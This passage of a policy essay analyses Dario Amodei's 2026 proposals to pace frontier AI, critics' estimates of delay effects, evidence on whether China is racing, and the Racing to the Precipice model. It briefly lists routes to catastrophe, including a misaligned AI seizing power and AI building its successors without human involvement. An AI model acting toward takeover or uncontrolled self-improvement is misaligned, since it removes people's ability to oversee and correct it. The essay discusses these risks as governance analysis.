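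In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that counting the lead in months understates the American advantage. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. As AI does more research and other work, more computing power increasingly means more researchers and experiments, and more workers for the economy and the army. A country with that advantage could let its rival narrow the gap and still expect to pull ahead again. Parrack acknowledges that this could fail if China pooled its computers while American companies kept theirs separate, or if the export controls broke down during the slowdown.

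Parrack's argument gives Washington more room than Amodei's does, but it depends on the same controls. It also assumes that the United States will be willing to pull ahead again, which means using AI to speed up AI research, the practice Amodei proposes to limit in his second essay.

### Part 2: laws and voluntary delays

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, proposes five principles for American legislation:

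1. Companies must assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and must disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside testers whom they license, must test frontier models.
3. Every frontier company must admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit must prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement or understanding.
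5. Government must be able to pace the frontier, by blocking the training or use of models that pass certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Under Amodei's proposed speed limit, a company could not use a significantly stronger model to improve the capabilities of future models for the first 60 to 90 days after developing it, and an agency could extend this waiting period. He chose a waiting period over a total ban because AI has helped with AI development for years, for instance by writing code to filter data, and a ban would cover a great deal of ordinary work. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and that he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm.

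Anthropic also adopted its own experimental 14-day waiting period for each model that advances the frontier. It delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment work, and Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay.

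Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial", given that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is referring to the race among American companies, which the chip controls do not slow.

Amodei still opposes stopping or pausing AI development, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely.

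Part 2 deals with China briefly. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China, that it must weigh worries about China against safety, and that its advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. He supports three export-control bills and would pursue coordination with China on AI safety while keeping the controls. His tone is more relaxed than in September, when he stressed what would happen if the Americans slowed too much. This may be partly because Part 2 is mostly about domestic law.

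### What the delays would achieve

The AI Futures Project replied the next day with estimates of what each of Amodei's measures would do, based on its model of how AI progress speeds up as AI takes over research. Lifland reported delays to two milestones, an AI that can fully automate AI research and an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Assumption | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
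| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days to the arrival of dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period | The company keeps it up while AI progress accelerates | About 2 weeks to automated AI research, about 4 weeks to automated white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | It starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model | About 2 months to automated AI research, about 3.5 to 5 months to automated white-collar work |

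These are medians of wide ranges. Lifland thinks the estimate for the pretraining delay is slightly too low and calls the assumptions about the 60- to 90-day period generous. The numbers depend on the group's own model, so the comparison between measures is more reliable than any single figure.

The pretraining delay achieves so little because the company's researchers and computers keep working, and the run can use whatever they learn in the meantime. A waiting period has a larger effect because the company must do its research with an older AI assistant. This effect presumably grows as AI does more of the research, which would explain why the second milestone slips further than the first.

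The six-week delay may still hurt Anthropic, because customers may leave for a competitor even if the world reaches dangerous AI only days later. Amodei can therefore be right that the sacrifice is large even if Lifland is right that the benefit is small. That would be a poor trade for someone who cares about safety, although the delay may also help by protecting the weights and improving alignment, which the model doesn't measure.

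Lifland's group prefers to limit how much computing power companies use to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. Companies would then shift computing power from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work. In one example, a company cuts the share it uses for capabilities research from 64% to 19%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

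They disagree with Amodei's fifth principle mainly over what a regulator can measure. To decide whether a model's safety has kept up with its abilities, an official would have to make judgements that the science of risk assessment can't yet settle. An auditor can measure a share of computing power more easily. Lifland still thinks the government should have the power to block dangerous models, because the alternative is to trust the companies' judgement.

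### Whether to pause before China agrees

The deeper disagreement is about how much time alignment needs. Amodei hopes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland's group doubts that a domestic slowdown could be enough, because it doesn't believe anyone is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence, even with AI helping with the research. For the same reason, Larsen and Dean think the year gained by their own proposed cap would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use it to negotiate a more lasting agreement.

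This is why the group calls for the United States to pause first, partly as a signal to China. Amodei's measures are a much weaker signal. The Chinese government has little reason to conclude that the Americans are frightened of AI when it sees the leading American company wait 14 days while its chief executive lobbies to cut off China's supply of chips.

The economics blog Noahpinion argued the opposite in September. It accepted that both countries have an interest in strict safeguards and perhaps in regulating the pace of AI, but argued that the Chinese Communist Party is power-seeking and would be much more likely to cooperate with a United States that was comfortably ahead. Amodei had made a related argument in February 2025, when ChinaTalk asked how someone who had warned against racing could support export controls. He answered that the two positions "aren't really opposed", because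 he worried particularly about a race between equally matched countries.

Noahpinion fears that China would refuse because it hoped to win, while Lifland's group fears that it would refuse because it thought the warnings were a trick. Both reasons could apply at once. A larger American lead would reduce China's hope of winning but not its suspicion. An American pause of a month or two, with the chip controls still in force, would address the suspicion while only modestly raising China's hope of winning, and it would give China an opportunity to respond.

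Amodei's best reply is that a pause meant as a signal could be hard to end, especially if China responded with talks but not restraint. The political pressure to continue would grow as the lead shrank. He could also argue that American companies don't act as a unit, so a pause the government couldn't enforce would mostly punish the companies that obeyed it. These are reasons to prepare the verification and the laws before a pause, as *Pacing the Frontier* had requested four months earlier.

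### The post of 6 December

On 6 December Amodei wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause AI development alone, but that they should join a verified pause that included China. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) quotes him as saying that the chance of China's joining was "very low", "but we should try". Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, summed up the condition as a verifiable global freeze.

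Anthropic had already set this condition in June, when it argued that a real pause would need major companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop together under rules that everyone could verify, as CNA reported in *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). But the post is in tension with the essay from six days earlier, which called a pause undesirable as well as infeasible. Including China removes only one of the essay's three reasons against a pause, the danger that an authoritarian state would build AI first. A pause would still postpone the benefits, and Amodei still believes that companies can build AI safely. By agreeing to join one anyway, he accepted that more time could be worth postponing the benefits.

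He also doubted that such an agreement would last, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026). He thought a worldwide slowdown was more realistic, in which democracies would regulate their own companies and use security and export measures to hold China back, while China would limit its own AI because the technology threatens the Communist Party.

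This last point is a real change. In January, and again in a September television interview that Shultz reported, Amodei had expected Chinese restraint only on biological weapons. Now he was saying the Chinese government had a selfish reason for restraint, the kind his critics had said he was overlooking. He did not go as far as they would like. A party that fears what chatbots might tell its citizens may censor them heavily and still build military AI as fast as it can.

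Reports differ on which measures he expects to provide the extra time. According to AsiaOne's account, taken from Reuters, he expects a global pause to give safety research an extra year or two. According to Jeong (정, 2026), in the Korean news report *美만 AI 개발 멈춰선 안 돼*, he expects at least a year or two from the wider set of measures, including controls on chips and distillation. If Jeong is right, Amodei thinks that holding China back could by itself yield most of the time he wants. By the arithmetic above, with a six-month lead and American companies at half speed, gaining two years would require the controls to hold China to about 63% of full American speed.

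### How far this is from the entente

Under Amodei's 2024 entente strategy, a coalition of democracies would scale up quickly, which Tegmark read as a call to race. Amodei's 2026 essays can't fairly be read that way, because he wants legal limits on the speed of companies in the leading country and has imposed small limits on his own company. In January he hoped to use chip controls to buy time, and in September he turned that hope into a plan.

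Amodei's view of what a lead is for has changed more than his view of speed. According to 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'*, he argued in January 2025 that a temporary lead could become a "durable advantage", with AI helping to build better AI. Anthropic's May 2026 paper still described the main task as avoiding "squandering our advantage". The speed limit in Part 2 would restrain the process that was supposed to make the lead permanent, because a country that waits two or three months before using each new model for research gives up some of its chance to break away. Amodei has moved from trying to keep the lead for good towards using it to allow a slower pace, as Aschenbrenner recommended in 2024.

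Amodei has also changed when he would negotiate. In his 2024 plan, the coalition would first isolate its adversaries and then expect them to come to terms. He now wants to coordinate with China on safety while the controls are still in force, and in Part 2 he welcomed the hotline for AI incidents that the two governments had set up in the autumn.

Much of the rest of Amodei's position is unchanged. He still wants the democracies to reach powerful AI first, still sees chips as the main way to ensure it, and still refuses to stop alone. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) quotes him writing in the September essay that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger". By the definition used here, his position remains national-race framing, because it describes a contest that one side must lead and allows only as much time for safety as the lead provides.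 If alignment turned out to need three years and the lead was one, the limit in his September essay would have American companies continue before they were ready. By contrast, he has promised that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely, and he hasn't explained which would take priority.

The AI Futures Project accepts nearly the same limit in Plan B, its last resort. Amodei now agrees that Washington should try for a verified pause, so he and the project differ mainly over whether American companies should stop while the governments talk.

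## Is the race with China a fact the labs face or one they help make?

Amodei would let the democracies slow down only as far as their lead allows. Lifland's last resort is to go as slowly as possible without losing to China. Both rules assume a rival that is heading for the same goal and would keep going if the Americans slowed down. If China is that rival, American labs are reacting to a danger they didn't create, but if China is moving mainly because the Americans are, the labs are helping to create the danger they cite.

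"We are in a race with China" combines three claims: that China is trying to build superintelligence first, that it could succeed, and that it would carry on if the United States slowed down. Each can be true without the others. A country with no plan to be first could still pass a rival that stopped, and one determined to win might not have the chips.

### What Chinese policy asks for

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks and governance of frontier AI, made the best-known case that the race story went beyond the evidence. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argued that the story of a US-China contest "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction" (quoted at length in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). He reasoned that there is no race unless both sides want to win it. He found that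 hardly anyone outside the West promoted the strong version of the story, and that it didn't fit the way China describes or develops AI. He thought the race to AGI that did exist was mainly between American companies.

Chinese policy documents support him. The AI+ Initiative, the government's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in May 2026, compares it to Internet+, a similar Chinese plan from 2015. AI+ mainly aims to get industries to use AI, which Beijing hopes will raise growth and ease the country's demographic problems. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 does mention AGI, but commits the country only to "explore development paths" towards it. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

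The Transformer article was written by someone who has also written a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the two are not independent sources. But China specialists with no such tie say much the same. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in written testimony in April 2026 that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers (Chan 2026). Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Communist Party tends to ask what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now.

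China's emphasis on adoption doesn't prove a lack of ambition, however. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* attributes it largely to American export controls, which have left China short of chips and led it to spread cheap models that are nearly as good as the best. A government in that position might want superintelligence but see no point in announcing a race it expected to lose. But Internet+ had the same emphasis seven years before the main controls began, which suggests that Beijing would care about adoption even without them.

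A government could also hide a superintelligence programme, but it would have trouble hiding the data centres. In the scenario *AI 2027*, Beijing gathers most new chips at one guarded site from mid-2026. In May 2026, Transformer found no concerted move to centralise computing power. In November, the Huawei site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia held chips worth less than a tenth of what Huawei was expected to make that year, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and production estimates.

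*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* notes evidence that Western observers have historically overestimated Chinese progress in AI. Transformer repeats a *New Yorker* report that Sam Altman warned American intelligence agencies in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. According to the report, one official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch.

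### Chinese labs that want AGI

The best evidence that China is racing comes from its companies. Executives at DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put about 20 billion yuan of his own money into the company's first outside funding round, which raised 50 billion yuan. People had expected a state chip fund to lead the round, according to the South China Morning Post's *How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip*, but Liang led it himself and so kept control of the company's direction. He repeatedly told investors he remained committed to AGI.

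A document claiming to be a transcript of that four-hour meeting spread online in July 2026. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* published parts of it, in which Liang discussed his technical route to AGI and the shortage of computing power compared with the United States. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, reported that DeepSeek then suspended a second funding round. They described the remarks as "widely attributed" to Liang, so his exact words are less certain than the ambition, which other reports confirm.

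It would be inconsistent to discount these companies for being private, because people who say that America is racing mostly mean OpenAI and Anthropic, which are private too. By that standard China is also racing, but with far less money. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by the time of the Transformer article, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* put the AI revenue of China's six leading AI companies at about 10% of the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

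The Chinese state also behaves as if AI matters a great deal. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (two of whom work for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence) accept Ó hÉigeartaigh's account of how the race story spread, but they list signs that Beijing is becoming more active on AI. The Bank of China has announced 1 trillion yuan of investment in AI and robotics, and the authorities have warned leading AI figures not to travel to the United States, where they might be detained or pressed for secrets.

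The Chinese government also wanted to lead in AI before the current alarm. The State Council's 2017 plan aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Ó hÉigeartaigh's slides for a 2019 talk, *AGI: Racing and cooperating*, quoted a Chinese aim "to build China's first-mover advantage" in AI, so he knew of this ambition when he later called the race a fiction. He argues that leading an industry is a different aim from reaching superintelligence first and using it to dominate other countries.

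A Hoover Institution (2026) working paper describes two "barely controlled" races, one between perhaps five companies and the other between the two superpowers. The evidence supports a weaker claim. Several Chinese companies want AGI, and the state wants to lead in AI and depend less on foreign technology, but no public evidence shows the state itself trying to build superintelligence first.

That judgement could soon be out of date. In a 2025 essay for The Wire China, *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke reported that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubted AGI was close and thought current methods would probably not be enough to reach it. AI has since taken over a good part of the work in American labs, so advisers who doubted AGI on technical grounds have much less reason to doubt it now.

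### Chips, data centres and months

China is far behind in computing power, which analysts measure in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic as an H100, according to Epoch AI, whose estimates for 2026 are below.

| Measure | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced in 2026 | 5.9 million | 1.5 million |
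| Computing power of those chips, in H100-equivalents | 23 million | 880,000 |

Huawei makes less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, and at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's range. Comparing the companies overstates the gap between the countries, because Nvidia sells around the world and China also gets chips from elsewhere. Of the AI computing power added since 2022, 72% is in the United States and about 10% is in China, roughly a seventh as much.

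Huawei's main difficulty is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. If it had to rely on Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Export controls also keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

Horinger, the site with about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, has 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a larger site in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by ByteDance, with 123,000, which is still only about a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI expects that site to triple by the third quarter of 2027. DeepSeek reportedly plans a one-gigawatt data centre nearby, partly running by the end of 2027 or early 2028 (Oladimeji, 2026, *DeepSeek Plans 1GW Data Center in Inner Mongolia, China*).

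American decisions account for much of China's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of the country's total and eight times what Horinger holds. Legal sales could matter even more. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. Washington has since allowed some H200 sales under conditions. China's ability to race over the next few years therefore depends as much on US export policy as on Beijing's intentions.

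Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than Chinese hardware is. Estimates from 2025 put the gap at six to ten months, and Anthropic's paper on 2028 still put it at months. These are rough judgements, and test scores don't convert neatly into time. The website *US vs China*, citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index, puts the best American model only 2.7 percentage points ahead of the best Chinese one, down from 17.5 to 31.6 points in early 2023. But a model can match another on a leaderboard and still be worse at working independently for a week.

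One reason for the difference is that a single training run needs far fewer chips than a whole industry does. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, tested a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it had trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese chips. The model activates only about 3% of its parameters at a time, so training it took about 10²⁵ operations. Cunningham estimated that the chips could have done this in about 33 days and found the claim technically feasible, although the model performs far worse than the leading models.

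He also estimated the computation behind Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese model, at about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Fifty thousand Ascend 950s could do that in roughly 49 days, compared with five days for the same number of Nvidia's GB300s. At the same rate, the Ascends would need nearly seven months for a run of 10²⁶ operations, the ceiling Kaplan gave for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, and 100,000 of them would need three and a half months. These figures cover only the final run, which may use a fifth or less of the computing power used to develop a model.

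China can probably build a model close to the best without any American chips, some months after the Americans do, but it is much less likely to get there first. Experiments use most of a lab's computing power, and a shortage of it hurts more as AI does more of the research. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reports, from minutes of the meeting, that Liang told investors the biggest gap with the United States was in resources.

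The Lowy Institute published an argument that if American labs reach superintelligence, Chinese labs will probably follow soon after, so the United States is no more likely to keep a monopoly than it was with the atomic bomb. This weakens the case for racing to dominate, because American dominance would be brief. But it also supports Amodei's narrower worry, because a country only months behind would take the lead within months if the Americans stopped and it didn't.

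A better model is also only one kind of lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never explains what a lead consists of. One country could have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while the other uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. If adoption matters most, China is already competing seriously, but that contest gives no one a reason to rush towards superintelligence.

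### Whether China would carry on alone

Chinese companies would be unlikely to stop merely because Anthropic did. They compete with one another for customers and investors, and a rival's pause would be a commercial opportunity. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, raised $3.5 billion in its latest round, at a valuation of $35 billion. The pace at which these companies would continue is harder to predict, because much of their progress depends on the United States.

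This dependence is partly technical. Chinese labs learn from American research and products, and Anthropic says they also distil American models on a large scale. The dependence is also political, because officials in each country decide how much money and electricity to give AI partly based on what the other is doing.

A race can sustain itself this way even if neither side wanted it at the start. The 2017 Chinese plan alarmed American defence and technology circles. In 2022 US officials, increasingly worried about AGI, restricted China's access to advanced chips. This gave Beijing a stronger reason to build its own chip industry, which American hawks could then cite as proof of Chinese ambition. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* calls this a "snowball effect" and warns that a cornered China will look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. Phenomenal World (2025) judged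 the chip restrictions at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it.

Safety researchers helped start this sequence. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo traces the idea of controlling computing power partly to work by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and Jack Clark (later a co-founder of Anthropic) on the misuse of AI. He argues that around 2021 and 2022, a general concern about misuse turned into a focus on China as the authoritarian state that might get to AGI first. This shows that the worry about AGI and the policy towards China developed together, but not that the researchers wanted a race.

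The snowball account leaves out how much of China's effort came first. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* points out that Chinese work on domestic chips was under way for years before the current AI boom. The effort hasn't slackened since Washington eased some of its export controls. Inner Mongolia plans to expand its computing infrastructure more than tenfold, and Trivium China (2026) doubts that the plan assumes access to Nvidia chips. Beijing may expect the controls to return, in which case American policy started a push that easing the controls can't easily stop.

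Ó hÉigeartaigh had worried about this kind of feedback long before the controls existed. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) assessed the risks of the race narrative separately from those of an actual race. One risk they named was an incentive to cut corners, which can arise as soon as people believe they are racing. But they also thought the rhetoric reflected "real shifts in strategy", including China's announcement of ambitious goals for leadership in AI.

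The 2025 work adds a reason the narrative is hard to dislodge. Some officials will want to win a race to superintelligence. Others will think superintelligence is a fantasy but still want their country to stay ahead in an important technology. Both groups can support the same subsidies and resistance to regulation, so the policy can go ahead without anyone settling whether China is pursuing AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh compares this to nuclear deterrence and doubts that deterrence would have worked if leaders had held vastly different ideas of what the bombs could do.

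The race narrative could become self-fulfilling if Beijing adopted Washington's view of AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to if the narrative takes hold. A government that thinks of AI as something like electricity has no reason to fear arriving second, but it would have an urgent one if it came to believe Aschenbrenner's claim that a short lead would disarm every other country. Transformer reports a smaller effect at a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, held as the White House published its plan for "global dominance" in AI. One Chinese participant said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

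Convincing Beijing that superintelligence is near could also make a treaty more likely. Leaders who think AI might escape control have a reason to sign a treaty limiting it that leaders who think it is like electricity lack. Whether American warnings push China towards a race or a deal probably depends on whether Beijing hears mainly about the technology's power or its dangers, and on whether anyone offers a deal.

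There are some signs that China would be interested in cooperating. The Wire China essay points to a Chinese counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes, launched in February 2025 with an offer of international cooperation, and to Premier Li Qiang's action plan on AI governance that summer. Western governments left Chinese institutions out of the international network of safety institutes. But supporting cooperation in general is a much smaller commitment than letting inspectors into China's data centres would be. Beijing has also responded to Amodei's proposals with hostility.

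This matters because it affects how much time the Americans could gain by slowing down. Suppose the American lead is *L* and both countries now advance at the same speed. Let *b* be the share of any American slowdown that China would copy, for whatever reason. If the Americans slow to a fraction *s* of full speed, China slows to 1 − *b*(1 − *s*), and the gap closes at a rate of (1 − *b*)(1 − *s*). The Americans gain *L*/(1 − *b*) of extra time before China catches up, however sharply they slow.

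If the Americans have a six-month lead and China copies none of their slowdown, they gain only six months. They gain a year if China copies half of the slowdown and two years if it copies three-quarters. Amodei wants a year or two, and he could get it without tighter chip controls if China's speed depended mostly on America's. The limit he proposed in September is correct only if China copies nothing (*b* = 0).

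Nobody has measured *b*, and it may differ between small and large slowdowns. But if Anthropic is right about the scale of distillation, *b* should be well above zero.

### Evidence that would settle it

If the race is driven by forces outside the labs, Chinese progress should continue at about the same rate when American progress slows or when American models become harder to copy. We would also expect Beijing to concentrate chips in a few sites under its control, set a public or leaked target for AGI, and impose secrecy on researchers who now publish freely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that neither country yet has the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. China would also reject a verifiable offer of equal limits, even one that left it no worse off relative to the United States.

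If the race is largely self-made, Chinese budgets and emergency programmes would follow American model releases and new restrictions, and Chinese officials would cite those American actions as the reason. Progress in China would slow when American labs held back their best models. Beijing would accept limits that also bound American companies. American companies would go on at full speed however far ahead they were, because they would really be competing with one another.

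Much of this evidence can be gathered. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests tracking the electricity that Chinese data centres consume, how smuggling affects the export controls, and the most important Chinese organisations and researchers. Satellite images already reveal new sites within months. The best test is to slow down and watch. Anthropic's six-week delay is too short to show an effect, and a delay long enough to be informative would use up some of the lead.

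An American government could reduce the disadvantage of slowing down alone by first offering China matched limits. Amodei's case would be stronger if China refused and weaker if it accepted. In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, Gwern observes that a race is easy to win when only one side is racing, and asks what the winner would do with a lead of a year or two.

The United States has previously raced against a country that wasn't competing. American and British scientists began work on the atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one. Germany decided against a large bomb programme in 1942, but Allied investigators didn't find this out until late 1944. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project when he learned of it, but nearly all his colleagues kept working on the bomb.

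## Does a race oblige careful developers to lead it?

A developer whose rival is still racing has a harder decision than Rotblat had. Grant, for the sake of argument, that several companies and at least one authoritarian government are trying to build powerful AI and will not stop of their own accord. Some people in and around the labs conclude that careful developers then have a duty to get there first. Their argument has three premises:

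1. Somebody will build powerful AI whether or not careful developers take part.
2. The result would be worse if a careless company or an authoritarian state built it first.
3. A careful developer in the lead can spend that lead on safety and pull its competitors up to its own standards.

So careful developers should lead.

Amodei comes closest to making this argument. He writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and that Anthropic's record supports its founding idea that a careful company at the frontier would lower the risk from the whole industry. Anthropic also warned in June 2026 that one-sided slowdowns could backfire if less cautious developers carried on, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). But Amodei doesn't conclude that careful developers should simply go faster, and since September he has wanted them to slow down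 as far as their lead allows.

Others are certainly building powerful AI now, but the argument that somebody will build it anyway also depends on them getting there about as soon if the careful developers stopped. Even if staying in the race is better than leaving it, a careful company could stay close behind the leader rather than lead.

### Pulling the others up

Amodei's account of the Race to the Top relies mostly on recruitment. He says many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done this, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Competitors can also copy the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

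He names no company or practice, and he has an obvious interest in the story being true. The embedded evaluators may be a better example. Anthropic admitted them voluntarily, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence later recommended similar steps for the whole industry. That order of events fits his story, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's example led to the recommendation.

Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback. A company in front can pull its competitors upward with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". A better model shows competitors what is possible and gives their investors a reason to spend more. He says Anthropic has tried to manage this tension for six years, made many mistakes, and at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead. He thinks the record supports the strategy overall. But he doesn't estimate how much Anthropic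 has sped up the field or how much safer it has made its competitors, so a reader can't tell which effect is larger.

In a footnote he adds that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. This weakens the case for leading in particular. A company in second or third place can publish the same techniques, attract some of the same recruits and admit the same evaluators. But it can't slow down without falling further behind, so the argument for leading depends mainly on the extra time a lead provides.

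### What the time is worth

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, supports restraint in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He describes a developer using up its lead as "burning a lead", but this gives a single company very little time. In a passage quoted by the LessWrong user StanislavKrym in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and they are closer still to one another.

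Ordinary safety measures would barely shorten a lead of one to two years. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimated that the safety rules then under discussion would add about 1% to the cost of training a model, and that the next round of demands might add another 1%. A country with ten times its rival's computing power would then have the equivalent of about 9.8 times. He equates the tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. If time leads grow with the logarithm of computing power, a 2% increase in cost shortens that lead by three to six days. A developer can therefore take these precautions and still lead. Safety conflicts with keeping the lead when the measures take months, such as holding back a model until somebody understands why it misbehaved.

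Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against Racing to AGI* that racing also makes safety research less useful. They borrow a model from Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its AI's abilities stay below the level it knows how to handle. Much safety research consists of tests that show when a system is about to cross that line, and these are of little use if racing keeps a developer from stopping. Racing also shortens the time researchers have to study each generation of AI and use it for safety work before the next one replaces it. If racing doubles the speed of development, they have half as long.

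They acknowledge that slowing AI down may slow alignment too, because alignment researchers need capable models to study and capable AI assistants to help them. In 2023 Amodei rejected a pause for a similar reason, which is weaker now that he calls current models a gold mine for research.

Alignment would also solve only part of the problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe. One is a misaligned AI seizing power. The others are a small group using obedient AI to take over, a war to stop a rival's programme, a series of shocks that breaks down society, and a gradual handover of power to machines because everyone finds it convenient. Preventing those takes laws, treaties and institutional changes, and a lead of a few months is too short for most of that.

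### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contains the best-known model of how a race reduces safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works without a disaster.

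A team scores 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins safely, the team scores 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, but considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, 0.8 for the leader and 0.5 for the follower, so the lead, Δ, is 0.3. The leader would like to be perfectly safe, but then the follower could overtake it while still taking some safety precautions. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the follower can narrowly win with a level slightly below *s* − Δ, for an expected score of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). It will therefore overtake whenever *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* > Δ/*e*. To stay ahead, the leader must keep its safety level at or below Δ/*e*.

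With enmity at 1, the leader in this example chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. With enmity at 0.5, it can choose 0.6, and the chance falls to 40%. Doubling the lead to 0.6 while leaving enmity at 1 has the same effect.

More teams raise the chance of disaster because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. If enmity and the maximum capability are both 1, the average gap between the top two of *n* teams is 1/(*n* + 1), and the chance of disaster is *n*/(*n* + 1). This chance is 67% with two teams, 75% with three and 83% with five. Halving enmity lowers the two-team figure to about 42%.

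The formula gives some support to the case for leading, because a longer lead means more safety. But in the model, a careful leader is no safer than a less scrupulous one with the same lead. Both would choose a safety level of Δ/*e*, since neither wants a disaster, and a leader that insisted on more would lose the race. The model also treats a new company as one more team, so founding a third careful lab alongside two others raises the calculated risk from 67% to 75%. Anthropic's founders could fairly object that the model leaves out their reason for starting a company, which was to change how the other teams behave.

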